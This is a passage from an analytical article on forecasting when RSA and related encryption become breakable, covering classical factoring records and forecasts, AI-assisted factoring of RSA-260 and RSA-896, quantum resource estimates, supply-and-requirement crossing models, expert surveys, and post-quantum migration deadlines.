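One could have said the same about RSA in 2019, after 25 years of published work, yet the estimate then fell 22-fold. Researchers had used up the savings available from known ideas, but they had overlooked an idea that made further savings possible.

On the other side, Gidney observes that the saying "attacks always get better" has held for quantum factoring over the past decade, but that doesn't explain why the next decade should be similar. Kahanamoku-Meyer and colleagues come closer to giving a reason, since they see "no fundamental obstacle" to further reducing the resources needed for factoring. Finding such reductions may also be getting easier. Language models helped find the November 2026 reduction in operations, and the Google paper notes that AI has sped up the search for better error-correcting codes.

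The cryptography engineer Valsorda bases his argument on three simultaneous trends: hardware is improving, algorithms need fewer and fewer resources, and error correction is becoming less demanding. He says the physics is outside his expertise and that he relies on what specialists tell him. But the breakdown of the 2025 estimate supports his general point, because two moderate gains, of about fourfold and fivefold, combined into a 22-fold gain.

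Another tenfold cut soon looks unlikely under Gidney's hardware assumptions. The number of logical qubits is close to the minimum for the best known method, and 18 months of further work has mostly reduced the number of operations. It would probably take a new idea as significant as the 2024 one, and nobody can reliably predict when such an idea will come.

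## How well did forecasts for factoring on ordinary computers hold up?

Most forecasts got the date badly wrong, with early ones underestimating progress and later ones mostly overestimating it. In 1977 one of RSA's inventors estimated that factoring a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years, but volunteers factored a slightly longer one 17 years later. Several later forecasters expected somebody to factor a 1,024-bit number between about 2014 and 2020, but as of December 2026 nobody has publicly done so.

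The usual test is a set of challenge numbers. RSA's inventors set one in 1977, and their company published a longer list in 1991. Cook (2026), in *New RSA number factored*, warns that the names are confusing because some give the length in decimal digits and others in bits. RSA-129, RSA-250 and RSA-260 are named by digits, while RSA-768 and RSA-896 are named by bits. RSA-768 has 232 digits, so it is smaller than RSA-250.

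### The forecasts and what happened

Ron Rivest supplied the 1977 estimate for Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American*. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T Bell Laboratories, published *The Future of Integer Factorization* in 1995. Around the end of the 1990s, Richard Brent, then at Oxford, fitted a curve to past records and extended it. Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul published *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* in 2001. Thorsten Kleinjung and 12 co-authors factored RSA-768 in December 2009, and their report on it included two forecasts for 1,024-bit numbers.

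| Forecast | Size | Predicted | Outcome | Main reason for the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivest, 1977 | 125 digits | 40 quadrillion years | April 1994 (129 digits) | Faulty estimate, then method and effort |
| Odlyzko, 1995 | 768 bits | In reach of an open project by 2004 | December 2009 | Effort |
| Odlyzko, 1995 | 1,024 bits | In reach of an open project around 2014 | No public result | Effort |
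| Brent, about 2000 | 768 bits | 2010 | December 2009 | None |
| Brent, about 2000 | 1,024 bits | 2018 | No public result | Effort, with no new method |
| Lenstra and Verheul, 2001 | 1,024 bits | Adequate until about 2002 | No public result | Method improved less than assumed |
| Kleinjung and colleagues, 2010 | 1,024 bits | Not within five years | Correct | None |
| Kleinjung and colleagues, 2010 | 1,024 bits | Well within ten years | No public result | Effort |

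### The 1977 estimate

Gardner printed Rivest's estimate along with a coded message and the offer of a $100 prize for decoding it. Decoding the message required factoring RSA-129. Some 600 volunteers working over the internet factored the number between September 1993 and April 1994, using about 1,600 machines. They used the quadratic sieve, a method Carl Pomerance had invented in 1981.

Much of the error in Rivest's estimate of 40 quadrillion years to factor a 125-digit number was there from the start, although people usually attribute it to unforeseen progress. When Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published their system in a journal in 1978, they included a table of factoring times for the fastest method they knew, on a machine doing a million operations a second. The table gives 74 years for a 100-digit number and 3.8 billion years for a 200-digit one. Rivest's estimate is about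 ten million times the table's figure for the 200-digit number, which is much harder to factor than a 125-digit one.

The formula behind the table gives a little over 20,000 years for 129 digits. The volunteers' work came to about 5,000 MIPS-years, where one MIPS-year is what a machine executing a million instructions a second does in a year. One operation in the 1978 table takes many instructions, so the method had improved by more than the factor of four these figures suggest. Still, even with the old method, dividing the work among 1,600 machines would have cut 20,000 years to about 13, and faster machines would have cut it further, so there was little reason to trust a 129-digit number for long.

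The inventors recommended 200-digit numbers for real use. A team in Germany factored one, RSA-200, in 2005. In this case, the advance came mostly from a better method, the number field sieve, which mathematicians developed around 1990. Like the quadratic sieve, it collects a huge number of arithmetic relations and then solves a very large system of equations, but the work grows more slowly as numbers get longer. Every general factoring record since 1996 has used it.

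A recent experiment helps separate the effect of better hardware from that of better methods. Heinrichs and Januszewski, in *cuda-mpqs*, describe a version of the quadratic sieve that runs entirely on graphics chips (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel. In July 2026 they used it to factor the 155-digit RSA-155. Better hardware and programming had taken the quadratic sieve from 129 digits to 155 in 32 years. The number field sieve, a newer method, had reached 155 digits by 1999 and has since reached 270. The comparison is a little unfair to the quadratic sieve because few people had a reason to push it further, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

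### Forecasts made around the turn of the century

Odlyzko estimated separately how much computing power factoring would require and how much would be available. He estimated that a 768-bit number would take about 200 million MIPS-years and a 1,024-bit number about 300 billion. An open internet project that attracted about a thousandth of the world's computing power could supply perhaps 2 billion MIPS-years in 2004, and between 100 billion and 10 trillion in 2014. His estimates of the computing required were, if anything, too high. Factoring RSA-155 in 1999 took about 8,000 MIPS-years, but he had allowed 30,000 for a number of that size.

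Odlyzko overestimated how much computing power factoring projects would attract. RSA-129 had drawn many participants, and he reasonably expected later projects to draw more, but factoring soon returned to a few specialist groups. Kleinjung's team used many hundreds of machines for almost two years, far fewer than a thousandth of the world's computers.

Brent did not model supply and effort at all. The work in the number field sieve grows in such a way that, if computing power increases exponentially, the cube root of the number of digits should rise roughly in a straight line. Brent fitted that line to the records:

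Y = 13.24 × D^(1/3) + 1928.6

Here *D* is the number of digits and *Y* is the predicted year for factoring a number of that length. This simple formula worked very well for ten years. It gives 2006 for RSA-200, which was factored in 2005, and the very end of 2009 for RSA-768, which Kleinjung's team factored that December. But it gives 2012 for RSA-250, which was factored eight years later, in February 2020.

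Lenstra and Verheul estimated how long a key had to be in a given year to offer the protection that the DES cipher had offered in 1982. By that standard, an RSA key needed 1,028 bits in 2002 and 2,054 bits in 2023. Their dates therefore mark the end of a safety margin, and scoring them as predictions of a public break would be unfair. However, they also judged that better methods had historically helped attackers about as much as better chips had, and made the testable assumption that methods alone would continue to halve the work every 18 months.

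That would cut the work about a hundredfold in ten years. Kleinjung's team needed almost 2,000 core-years for RSA-768 (a core-year is one processor core running for a year). Ten years later RSA-240, which is about twice as hard, took roughly 900 core-years on newer processors. The total improvement was only about fivefold, including the gains from newer processors. The RSA-240 team did find real savings within the number field sieve, and the job took less computation than earlier records had led them to expect.

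Kleinjung's team thought it "not unreasonable" to expect an academic team to factor a 1,024-bit number well within a decade of RSA-768, but a decade later the record was RSA-250, which is only six or seven times as hard as RSA-768. The forecast was reasonable given recent progress. The team estimated that RSA-768 was several thousand times as hard as a 512-bit number, which another team had first factored only ten years earlier, and that a 1,024-bit number would be only about a thousand times as hard as RSA-768.

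Changes in computing effort explain much of that slowdown. The team that factored RSA-155 in 1999 spent about 36 processor-years on sieving, the main stage of the work. Kleinjung's team spent about 1,500 core-years on sieving for RSA-768 in 2009, and *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports 2,450 core-years for RSA-250. Effort therefore grew about fortyfold between 1999 and 2009, and anyone extrapolating the record was unknowingly extrapolating that growth too. The growth then almost stopped, because RSA's company had ended its challenge and withdrawn the prizes in 2007, and academic groups had little to gain from a much larger run.

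### A public record is not a crossing date

The forecasts for 1,024 bits may have been less wrong than they look. A factoring record shows what somebody was willing to pay for and publish, which can be far less than a rich actor could afford. In 2003 Shamir and Eran Tromer estimated that purpose-built hardware costing about $10 million could do the main stage of factoring a 1,024-bit number within a year. Nobody has publicly built this hardware, and outsiders can't know whether an intelligence service has.

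Recent estimates put the price of factoring a 1,024-bit key within reach of many companies. Cryptographers at Google DeepMind, the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria calculated that factoring one such key directly would take between 500,000 and a million core-years (Antipov, 2026, *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*). The group had up to 300,000 cores for another experiment, and that many would need between about 20 months and a little over three years to factor the key. GPUs seem to be cheaper. Grover, Haile and colleagues (2026), in *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum*, put the cost at about $30 million. They all have ties to a company that sells quantum-resistant products, but their figure is close to a estimate scaled up from the actual cost of the 2026 records.

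An attacker who wanted many keys might pay much less for each. Antipov writes that a separate DeepMind paper estimates that, after a shared preparation costing roughly as much as one key, each further 1,024-bit key could cost about a thirtieth as much. The saving is still theoretical, as nobody has implemented the method.

The best-funded actors can therefore probably already factor 1,024-bit keys, and may have been able to for years, although there is no public record of it. Forecasts of 2014 or 2018 may have been about right for a large state but were certainly wrong for academic teams.

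### Three results in three months

The record set with RSA-250 stood for six and a half years. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, posted a factor of RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. Sixteen days later Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, announced the factors of that number, which he had found "with Claude", the AI model made by his employer, Anthropic. Lu followed with RSA-270 in November, which was not a record because it has 895 bits, one fewer than RSA-896.

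The recent computing figures below come from *Is RSA broken?*, an anonymous website that tracks factoring results. The fourth column gives the year from Brent's formula.

| Number | Bits | Factored | Brent's formula | Reported computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-768 | 768 | December 2009 | 2010 | Almost 2,000 core-years |
| RSA-240 | 795 | December 2019 | 2011 | About 900 core-years |
| RSA-250 | 829 | February 2020 | 2012 | About 2,700 core-years |
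| RSA-260 | 862 | 3 September 2026 | 2013 | About 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 896 | 19 September 2026 | 2014 | About 30 GPU-years |
| RSA-270 | 895 | November 2026 | 2014 | No figure |

By August 2026, the record had fallen more than 14 years behind Brent's formula. The burst of new results caused some alarm, but it made up only about two of those years.

The factoring results used existing mathematics. According to Eisele's *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (2026), Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs, and the run took ten days. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) likewise describes the achievement as coordinating computing capacity, with no new algorithm. A day after Lu's result, Hall wrote in *What's the tech behind the record-breaking RSA-260 crack?* that Lu had seemingly not used AI, and guessed that he had tested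 primes one by one. It later emerged that Lu had also moved the number field sieve to GPUs with AI help.

Emmanuel Thomé of Inria, who had worked on RSA-250, told Hall that factoring RSA-260 should take about three times as much computing, or some 8,000 core-years. Lu needed 13.5 GPU-years, so after the rewrite one GPU did the work of about 600 cores. Lu valued the computing at roughly $400,000. At the same price, RSA-896 would have cost about $900,000.

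### Skilled labour as part of the requirement

A few hundred thousand dollars is not much for a record that had stood since 2020. Many companies and universities could have paid it several years earlier, and suitable GPUs were already on sale. Thomé called the feat "certainly feasible". Those organizations lacked a program that ran the whole job efficiently on GPUs, and few people in the world could write one. The six researchers who factored RSA-250 included developers of the standard factoring software.

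Resource estimates in core-years or GPU-years leave out the skilled labour that factoring also requires. They assume that somebody has already written and tuned the software and will keep thousands of machines working on one calculation. For most of the record's history this omission did little harm, because the same specialists did the forecasting and the factoring and took their own skills for granted. In 2026 skilled labour became much cheaper, and somebody tracking only chip prices and published algorithms would have had no warning.

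The reduced need for expert labour was probably not the only cause. Weis ran the job on idle GPUs (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*), and Lu also used spare capacity. Both worked for AI companies, and far fewer people had access to 2,000 idle GPUs in 2020. Competition may also have contributed, since Weis's result came so soon after Lu's. But the supply of GPUs had grown steadily for years without producing a record. Three results in under three months look more like the effect of a sudden increase in how much expert programming one person could do.

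Resource requirements may not fall this way again, because rewriting software for better hardware brings a large gain once and further tuning usually brings less. But the rewritten software does make the capability available to more people, since the next team needs less expertise than the last.

### How far away is RSA-2048?

NIST rates RSA-1024 at 80 bits of security and RSA-2048 at 112. Each bit doubles the work, so by this rating RSA-2048 is 2^32, or about 4 billion, times as hard to factor as RSA-1024. According to the tracker, factoring RSA-1024 takes about 30 times as much work as factoring RSA-896. By these figures, factoring RSA-2048 would take roughly 130 billion times as much work as the current record.

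Other estimates are similar. Grover and colleagues give a factor of about 100 billion, and the tracker gives 35 billion. Cook, a mathematician, calculated about 10 billion from RSA-260, the record at the time. The estimates differ mainly because their formulas are accurate only for comparing growth over long ranges, and because NIST rounds its ratings to a few standard levels. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, also describes keys of 2,048 bits or more as secure against the newest results.

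Even the tracker's factor of 35 billion implies that factoring RSA-2048 would take about a trillion GPU-years. At Lu's price, that is some $30 quadrillion, hundreds of times the world's yearly economic output. RSA-896 is about 30 or 40 times as hard as RSA-768, and it took almost 17 years to get from one to the other. At that pace, reaching RSA-2048 would take more than a century. More money or better programming will not make RSA-2048 practical to factor on conventional computers, so the danger there comes almost entirely from a new method. For quantum computers, researchers already have a method but still need a machine that can run it.

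### When the method itself changes

HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, shows how abruptly a new method can lower a requirement. It had survived two years and two rounds of expert review in a NIST competition for signatures that quantum computers cannot forge. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. For the smallest version, the expected work fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed the scheme. According to Ivezic, its designers withdrew it the next day.

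The computing for RSA-896 cost several times as much and left RSA-2048 about as safe as before. AI supplied scarce expertise in both cases, but Weis used it to run a known method more cheaply, while on HAWK it produced a better method. The person guiding the HAWK work had a background in theoretical computer science but did not specialize in that branch of cryptography. A chart of the best known attack on HAWK would have shown no sign that a better one was coming.

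HAWK may be a poor guide to factoring, because it was new, while mathematicians have studied factoring intensively for half a century. New schemes have been broken before without AI, including SIKE, a candidate in an earlier part of NIST's programme that turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop. But Anthropic also describes an attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a cipher that NIST adopted in 2001 and that researchers have examined more closely than almost any other. The same model made the best known attack on that version 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is still far too slow to use, and full AES is unaffected, but 25 years of expert attention had not exhausted the possible improvements. Half a century of work on factoring is good evidence that a faster method is hard for people to find, but weaker evidence about what an AI model might find. The laboratories that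 announced new cryptographic weaknesses in December 2026 have not named the algorithms concerned.

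## How can a date be forecast when requirements fall and supply grows?

A forecaster has to project both the requirement and the supply and find when they meet. Some forecasts of quantum codebreaking projected only the supply, which makes their dates too late if methods keep improving. Forecasts that allow for better methods still disagree widely. In the 2026 models, the date by which there is an even chance of breaking RSA-2048, or the elliptic-curve encryption that protects Bitcoin, ranges from 2029 to about 2046.

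### The simplest model

Let R be today's requirement and S today's supply. If R halves every *a* years and S doubles every *b* years, they meet after *t* years:

t = log2(R/S) / (1/a + 1/b)

Here log2(R/S) is the number of doublings that separate supply from requirement, and the gap closes by 1/a + 1/b doublings each year. Halving the requirement closes the gap as much as doubling the supply.

These numbers are illustrative, not a forecast. Suppose R is 1,000,000 qubits and S is 1,000, so the gap is about ten doublings. Let *a* be 1.3 years, roughly the average halving time of the RSA-2048 estimates since 2012, and let *b* be 2 years. The gap then closes by 1.27 doublings a year, and S reaches R in about 8 years.

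| Change to the example | Years to crossing |
|---|---|
| None | 7.9 |
| Requirement stays fixed | 19.9 |
| Requirement halves every 4 years | 13.3 |
| Supply doubles every 4 years | 9.8 |
| Supply doubles every year | 5.6 |
| Requirement starts ten times higher | 10.5 |

In this example, the requirement's halving time matters most because the requirement is falling faster than supply is growing. If the requirement halved only every ten years, supply growth would matter most, and slowing its doubling time from two years to four would push the crossing from 17 years away to 28. In the original example, a tenfold error in the starting value of R or S moves the date by only 2.6 years, compared with 6.6 years if the requirement were fixed.

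The second row shows the most common error in this field, which is to compare today's requirement with future supply. This gives 20 years instead of 8, with the same hardware figures. For example, an invited talk at PQCrypto 2025, a conference on quantum-resistant cryptography, extrapolated from the growth of Google's chips, which went from 72 qubits in 2022 to 105 in 2024. The speaker calculated that at this rate RSA-2048 would be broken in 2088. The speaker assumed that the qubit count must grow 200,000-fold, which matches the 2019 estimate of 20 million qubits. With Gidney's 2025 estimate of just under 900,000, the same calculation gives 2072. The speaker also tried a doubling every 18 months, which gives about 2050 with the old requirement and 2044 with the new one.

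The opposite error is to assume that the requirement will keep falling at its past rate. In the teaching example, the two lines meet at about 15,000 qubits, far below the roughly 440,000 needed just to hold the input on Gidney's hardware. If the requirement stopped falling at 440,000, the lines would take almost 18 years to meet instead of 8. Forecasters can catch this error quickly by calculating the number of qubits at which the lines meet, as well as the date.

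### Where the model fails

Real requirements fall in steps. If supply doubles every two years, the 22-fold drop in May 2025 equaled nearly nine years of hardware growth. Hardware trends can also break. *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* (Sevilla and Riedel, 2020) cites an earlier study of 37 technologies that found a clear break in the trend for about a third of them.

An attacker also needs enough qubits, a low enough error rate, sufficient speed and the ability to run for hours or days without a fatal fault, all in the same machine. Each requirement has its own date for being met, and the attack becomes practical only on the last of them. If the qubit count will be sufficient in 8 years, the error rate in 5 and continuous operation in 12, the forecast is 12 years, and news about qubit counts barely affects it. Grover and colleagues build their forecast this way, with separate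 dates for the number of qubits, their error rate, the efficiency of error correction and the speed of decoding.

The highest qubit count and the lowest error rate may also come from different machines, in which case a forecast that combines them describes a machine nobody has built. Across 40 systems built between 2003 and 2020, Sevilla and Riedel found that machines with more qubits tended to have higher error rates for their time, although the pattern was weaker among superconducting machines alone.

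Finally, designers can trade one resource for another. Google's *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* estimates that, to break a key in about nine minutes, a machine with one-microsecond cycles would need about 25,000 physical qubits just to prepare the special states that the calculation consumes. A machine with 100-microsecond cycles would need 2.5 million, though it could use far fewer if the attacker were willing to wait. The forecaster must therefore fix the type of hardware and the longest acceptable running time before R has a single value, and then count machines of that type in S.

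### Barriers instead of qubit counts

The same Google paper argues that counting qubits is the wrong way to measure progress at this stage. It borrows a model from the history of technology, in which an "era of ferment" with many competing designs ends when one design becomes dominant. Early cars ran on steam, batteries or petrol, and a gradual measure such as miles per gallon described progress well only after petrol engines became dominant. Quantum computing still has at least five competing kinds of hardware. On this view, progress comes when a team overcomes a barrier, for example by getting error rates low enough for error correction to work or by linking separate modules into one machine.

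If this is right, a long period with little visible growth may end abruptly. A team that overcame every barrier to scaling while its machines were still small could build a large one soon afterwards, so success on small test problems might give little warning.

Recent hardware supports the argument. IBM's Condor chip has 1,121 qubits, more than ten times as many as Google's Willow, but Willow was the one with error rates low enough for error correction to work. Sevilla and Riedel's index, which combines qubit count and error rate, also fails to reflect this advance. It estimates how many high-quality logical qubits a machine could support, and a score of 1 marks the arrival of reliable error correction. Willow, with an average error of about 0.33%, scores only about 0.006.

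A smooth trend in the wrong measure can be worse than no trend. *Extrapolating quantum factoring* (2025), a deliberately naive exercise, starts from the largest numbers quantum computers had factored, which rose from 15 to 21 in about ten years. That is an increase of half a binary digit per decade. At that pace, reaching 2,048 binary digits would take some 40,000 years.

The weakness of Google's argument is that it gives no date. A forecaster has to estimate, from little data, how likely each barrier is to fall in a given year. As another illustration with made-up numbers, suppose that two barriers must fall one after the other and that each has a 20% chance of falling per year once work on it begins. The chance that both have fallen is 26% after five years, 62% after ten and 83% after fifteen. The possible dates are spread widely even though the example treats the yearly chances as known.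 Qubit counts also become important again once the barriers have fallen, because somebody still has to manufacture and operate hundreds of thousands of qubits, or at least tens of thousands.

### What forecasters have predicted

Published forecasts use three main methods: extrapolating trends, surveying experts and combining many people's predictions. Sevilla and Riedel's is the best-known extrapolation. *Quantum Horizon* (Gershteyn and Alber, 2026) models the threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum. Neither Gershteyn nor Alber works at a quantum computing organisation, but their model is unusually explicit about its inputs. The longest-running expert survey is the Global Risk Institute's, summarised by Mosca and Piani in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (2024) and *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has asked them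 since 2020 when a quantum computer will first factor any of the RSA challenge numbers (*When will a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm (or a similar one)*, 2020).

Some individuals have also given odds. The cryptographer Bernstein (2026) restated a forecast from 2023. Bankless' *Justin Drake puts quantum q-day odds at 50% by 2032* reports the view of Drake, an Ethereum researcher who co-wrote the Google paper on elliptic curves.

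| Forecast | Made | Event | Result | Treatment of the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and Riedel | Sep 2020 | RSA-2048 | 5% by mid-2039, 50% by early 2050, 95% by mid-2058 | Fixed |
| Bernstein | 2023 | RSA-2048 | 50% by 2029 in secret, 50% by 2032 in public | Expected to fall |
| Mosca and Piani | Dec 2024 | RSA-2048 within a day | 19–34% within 10 years | Left to each expert |
| Metaculus | Dec 2024 | Any RSA challenge number | 50% by May 2039 | Left to each user |
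| Metaculus | Jul 2025 | Any RSA challenge number | 50% by January 2040 | Left to each user |
| Mosca and Piani | Mar 2026 | RSA-2048 within a day | 28–49% within 10 years, 51–70% within 15 | Left to each expert |
| Drake, in Bankless | 2026 | Encryption in current use | 10% by 2030, 50% by 2032 | Personal judgement |
| Gershteyn and Alber | Jun 2026 | Elliptic-curve encryption | About 17% by 2035, 30% by 2040, 60% by 2050 | Halves every 4 to 20 years |
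| Grover and colleagues | Nov 2026 | RSA-2048 | 50% between 2029 and 2032, depending on scenario | Falls as methods improve |

Sevilla and Riedel took 39 superconducting systems from 2007 to 2020, kept only those that set a record for qubit count or error rate, and fitted an exponential trend to each measure. They then calculated when a machine following both trends would support 4,100 logical qubits, and repeated the process on 1,000 resampled versions of the data to get a range. They called the model optimistic because it used only the best results, ignored the trade-off between qubit count and error rate, and assumed that exponential progress would continue.

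All three reasons concern supply. Keeping the requirement fixed was a pessimistic assumption that turned out to matter. At an error rate of 0.1%, their 4,100 logical qubits require about 16 million physical qubits, 18 times what Gidney estimated five years later. They hoped the article would make people who predicted early dates admit they were assuming faster progress than the existing trend. But a forecaster could also reach an earlier date by accepting their hardware trend and expecting better algorithms. Their result was also sensitive to the choice of hardware data, since a fit starting in 2014 gave substantially earlier dates.

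Gershteyn and Alber let the requirement fall and run their model many times with inputs drawn from ranges. They assume that qubit counts double every 1 to 2.5 years, and that a working machine follows 2 to 12 years after there are enough qubits. These assumptions give a forecast centred on about 2052, which they combine, with equal weight, with expert surveys centred on 2038 to 2040. The combined forecast has two peaks, and its median, near 2046, falls in the unlikely stretch between them. Raising the weight on the surveys from a quarter to three quarters raises the chance of a working machine by 2035 from 8% to 24%, so much of the headline figure depends on a weight that they acknowledge they had no principled basis for choosing.

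They report that the hardware doubling time and the size of the requirement add most to the spread, while the rate at which the requirement falls adds little. This is partly because of the ranges they use. Their fastest fall, a halving every four years, is only a third of the average pace since 2012. It closes the gap by 0.25 doublings a year, compared with 0.4 to 1 for hardware growth. Assuming such a slowdown is defensible for Gidney's kind of machine, but less so across all kinds, given the new designs of early 2026.

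Company roadmaps give earlier dates. *Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator* (2025) uses them to estimate that IBM could break RSA-2048 in 2034, IonQ in 2033 and QuEra in 2028, but calls the roadmaps overly optimistic, especially QuEra's. *Brace for impact* (2025) plots roadmaps and falling resource estimates on one scale and marks 2027 to 2033 as the first plausible window. This avoids the error of assuming that requirements stay fixed, but the supply forecast still rests largely on what vendors say they will build.

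### Did the new estimates change anyone's mind?

Gidney's 22-fold cut in the requirement should have brought the forecast date forward by almost nine years for anyone who had assumed that the requirement was fixed and that supply doubled every two years. Anyone who had expected the requirement to keep halving every 16 months would have had no reason to change their date. The size of a forecaster's revision therefore roughly indicates what they had already assumed.

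Between the last two Global Risk Institute surveys, the ten-year estimate rose by 9 percentage points at the low end and 15 at the high end. About four of those points come from the ten-year window ending a year later, and the rest corresponds to bringing the date forward by one to three years. The experts named Gidney's result as a major advance, so either they had already expected much of the fall in qubit requirements, or they think something other than the number of qubits is holding the field back. The surveys of 2019 to 2021 gave higher odds for the mid-2030s than the latest survey did, according to Ivezic's (2026) review of the report.

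These shifts are close to the limit of what such a survey can detect. Each expert picks a band of probabilities, the middle one running from 30% to 70%, and the low and high averages come from reading the bands pessimistically or optimistically. Only 26 experts answered, down from 37 two years earlier, and none was based in China. The experts were also judging the chance of a machine that can factor an RSA-2048 number in under 24 hours, so Gidney's main design, which takes almost five days, would not count. Ivezic mainly complains that the survey closed before the early 2026 estimates, so it cannot show how they changed expert opinion.

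The Metaculus median moved eight months later between December 2024 and July 2025, although Gidney's estimate was published in between. This is weak evidence that forecasters had allowed for the fall in requirements, because there were only about 100 of them and some may not have revisited the question for years. Such medians can also be unstable. Metaculus' *When will it cost less than $1000 to calculate the private key* (2020) concerns a 2,048-bit RSA key, so it is closer to a forecast of when many actors could afford the capability. Its median was July 2040 in October 2024, with 40 forecasters, and August 2045 two months later, with 39.

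Bernstein did not need to revise his forecast. In April 2023, Mattsson (2023) offered the bet *$2050 that no quantum computer will break RSA2048 before 2050* on an email list about quantum-resistant cryptography, and Bernstein was one of three people who accepted. Bernstein criticised a popular chart of progress for treating error correction and algorithms as unchanging "when in fact they've been improving", and he expected them to keep improving. The estimates of 2025 and 2026 bore out that part of the argument. They have little bearing on Mattsson's main reason for doubt, which was supply. He expected investors to lose patience because small quantum computers have no profitable use, and he distrusted surveys of people who build the machines.

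Others did change their minds. *Predicting 2030*, on the PostQuantum site, moved its date to 2030, give or take two years, and listed Gidney's estimate first among its reasons. Valsorda (2026), in *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, wrote that the papers of early 2026 had made him far more worried about a break by around 2030. Aaronson, in *Will you heed my warnings NOW?*, reported that hardware specialists he trusts think a machine able to break encryption in current use should be possible by around 2029, but added that he is "not a timing guy". These people read the new papers closely, but they may not be representative, because someone whose view had not changed had less reason to publish.

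### A probability for each year

A single date leaves out most of what a forecaster knows. Suppose that in the teaching example the requirement is equally likely to halve every 1.3 years, halve every 4 years or stay fixed. The crossing then comes in about 8, 13 or 20 years. The average is almost 14 years, but there is a one-in-three chance of a crossing within about 8 years. With more inputs, a computer can draw thousands of combinations of values and calculate the share in which the crossing has happened by each year. The forecaster should also vary R, because it depends on uncertain hardware properties. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* uses the measured uncertainty in these properties to give its resource estimate as a range instead of a single figure.

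Cumulative probabilities also imply a risk for each year. Gershteyn and Alber's figures imply a chance of about 2% a year until 2035. If nobody has succeeded by then, the chance is 3% to 4% a year until 2040 and 5% to 6% a year in the following decade. Yearly risks let forecasters check and revise a forecast long before its median date. Grover and colleagues, for example, stated in advance which of their inputs they would change if hardware or methods departed from the predicted curves.

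A forecast needs to define the event as precisely as the date. Bernstein gives separate odds for a secret machine and a public one, with dates three years apart. Most of the 22 experts who answered the Global Risk Institute's question about covert research thought it could shift the timeline by two years or more. A complete forecast would name the actor, the key and the longest acceptable running time, state whether a secret success counts, and give a probability for each year. Valsorda argues that defenders should look mainly at the early years of such a forecast. He thinks this holds even if such a machine will most likely not be built in our lifetimes, because users want much better than even odds of being secure.

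## How early must a defence begin?

A defence has to begin years before the crossing date, because replacing encryption is slow and an attacker can copy messages now and read them once a machine can break the encryption. For some secrets it is probably already too late. Defenders against a dangerous AI capability may have only months between the first model that has it and wide availability, so many of the proposed defences would have to start before that model exists.

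### Mosca's inequality

The usual test comes from Michele Mosca, who also co-writes the Global Risk Institute's expert survey. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years the migration to new encryption will take, and *z* the years until somebody can break the old encryption. It is already too late for some data if

x + y > z

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 10 years, its migration to new encryption will take 7 years, and a machine that can break the old encryption will arrive in 12. If the hospital starts today, it will keep sending records under the old encryption until year 7. A record sent in year 1 stops being sensitive in year 11, before the machine arrives. Records sent between years 2 and 7 will still be sensitive in year 12, and anyone who kept copies can then read them. These five years of exposed records equal the amount by which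 the secrecy period plus the migration time (17 years) exceeds the time until the machine arrives (12 years). To avoid any exposure, the hospital would need to have started five years ago or to finish within two years.

Security specialists call this attack "store now, decrypt later". Once an attacker has a copy of the encrypted data, the owner can do nothing to protect it. Google gives the attack as the reason to hurry in replacing encryption for data in transit, and has already switched traffic in its Chrome browser and on its internal networks. The US National Security Agency, which both breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, warned in a press release of 2 December 2026 that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information", but did not indicate how much.

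The inequality is written with *z* as a known number, but it also works with probabilities. If a message sent today under RSA-2048 must stay secret for ten years, the relevant figure is the chance that a machine that can break RSA-2048 will exist within ten years. The experts in the latest Global Risk Institute survey put that chance at 28–49%.

The risk to a typical message is much lower, since an attacker must have copied it and then consider it worth decrypting. A machine built to Gidney's 2025 design would need almost five days per key, so it could break only about 70 a year. Google points out that the keys that encrypt web traffic are usually short-lived, so breaking one would expose little data. Diplomatic and military secrets are therefore in much more danger than ordinary browsing.

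For digital signatures, *x* is close to zero, because an attacker can't forge anything until the machine works. The defence may still have to begin early, because *y* is often longer. Google explains that signature keys are used in many different places and tend to last for years, which makes them harder to replace and more attractive to an attacker with limited machine time. Some devices also have signature checking built into their hardware, which the NSA warns may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. If such a device is bought in 2027 and stays in use for 15 years, its signatures must be safe until 2042, so the defence must be ready when the device is ordered.

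### Deadlines without a reliable date

Governments set deadlines without knowing *z*. NIST's draft guidance would deprecate RSA-2048 and similar systems after 2030, meaning that organisations could still use them but would have to accept the risk. It would forbid them after 2035. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 sets two dates for the most important federal systems, according to SecurityWeek and Cybersecurity Dive. The law firm Skadden (2026) describes a matching schedule for the defence department. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports a purchasing rule for national security systems and Google's own target. Britain and the European Union published their timetables in 2025.

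| Applies to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| RSA-2048 and similar systems, in NIST's draft | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |
| High-value US federal systems | End of 2030 for agreeing encryption keys, end of 2031 for signatures |
| All US defence department systems | Able to use post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030 or phased out, using it by the end of 2031 |
| New purchases for US national security systems | Quantum-resistant from 1 January 2027 |
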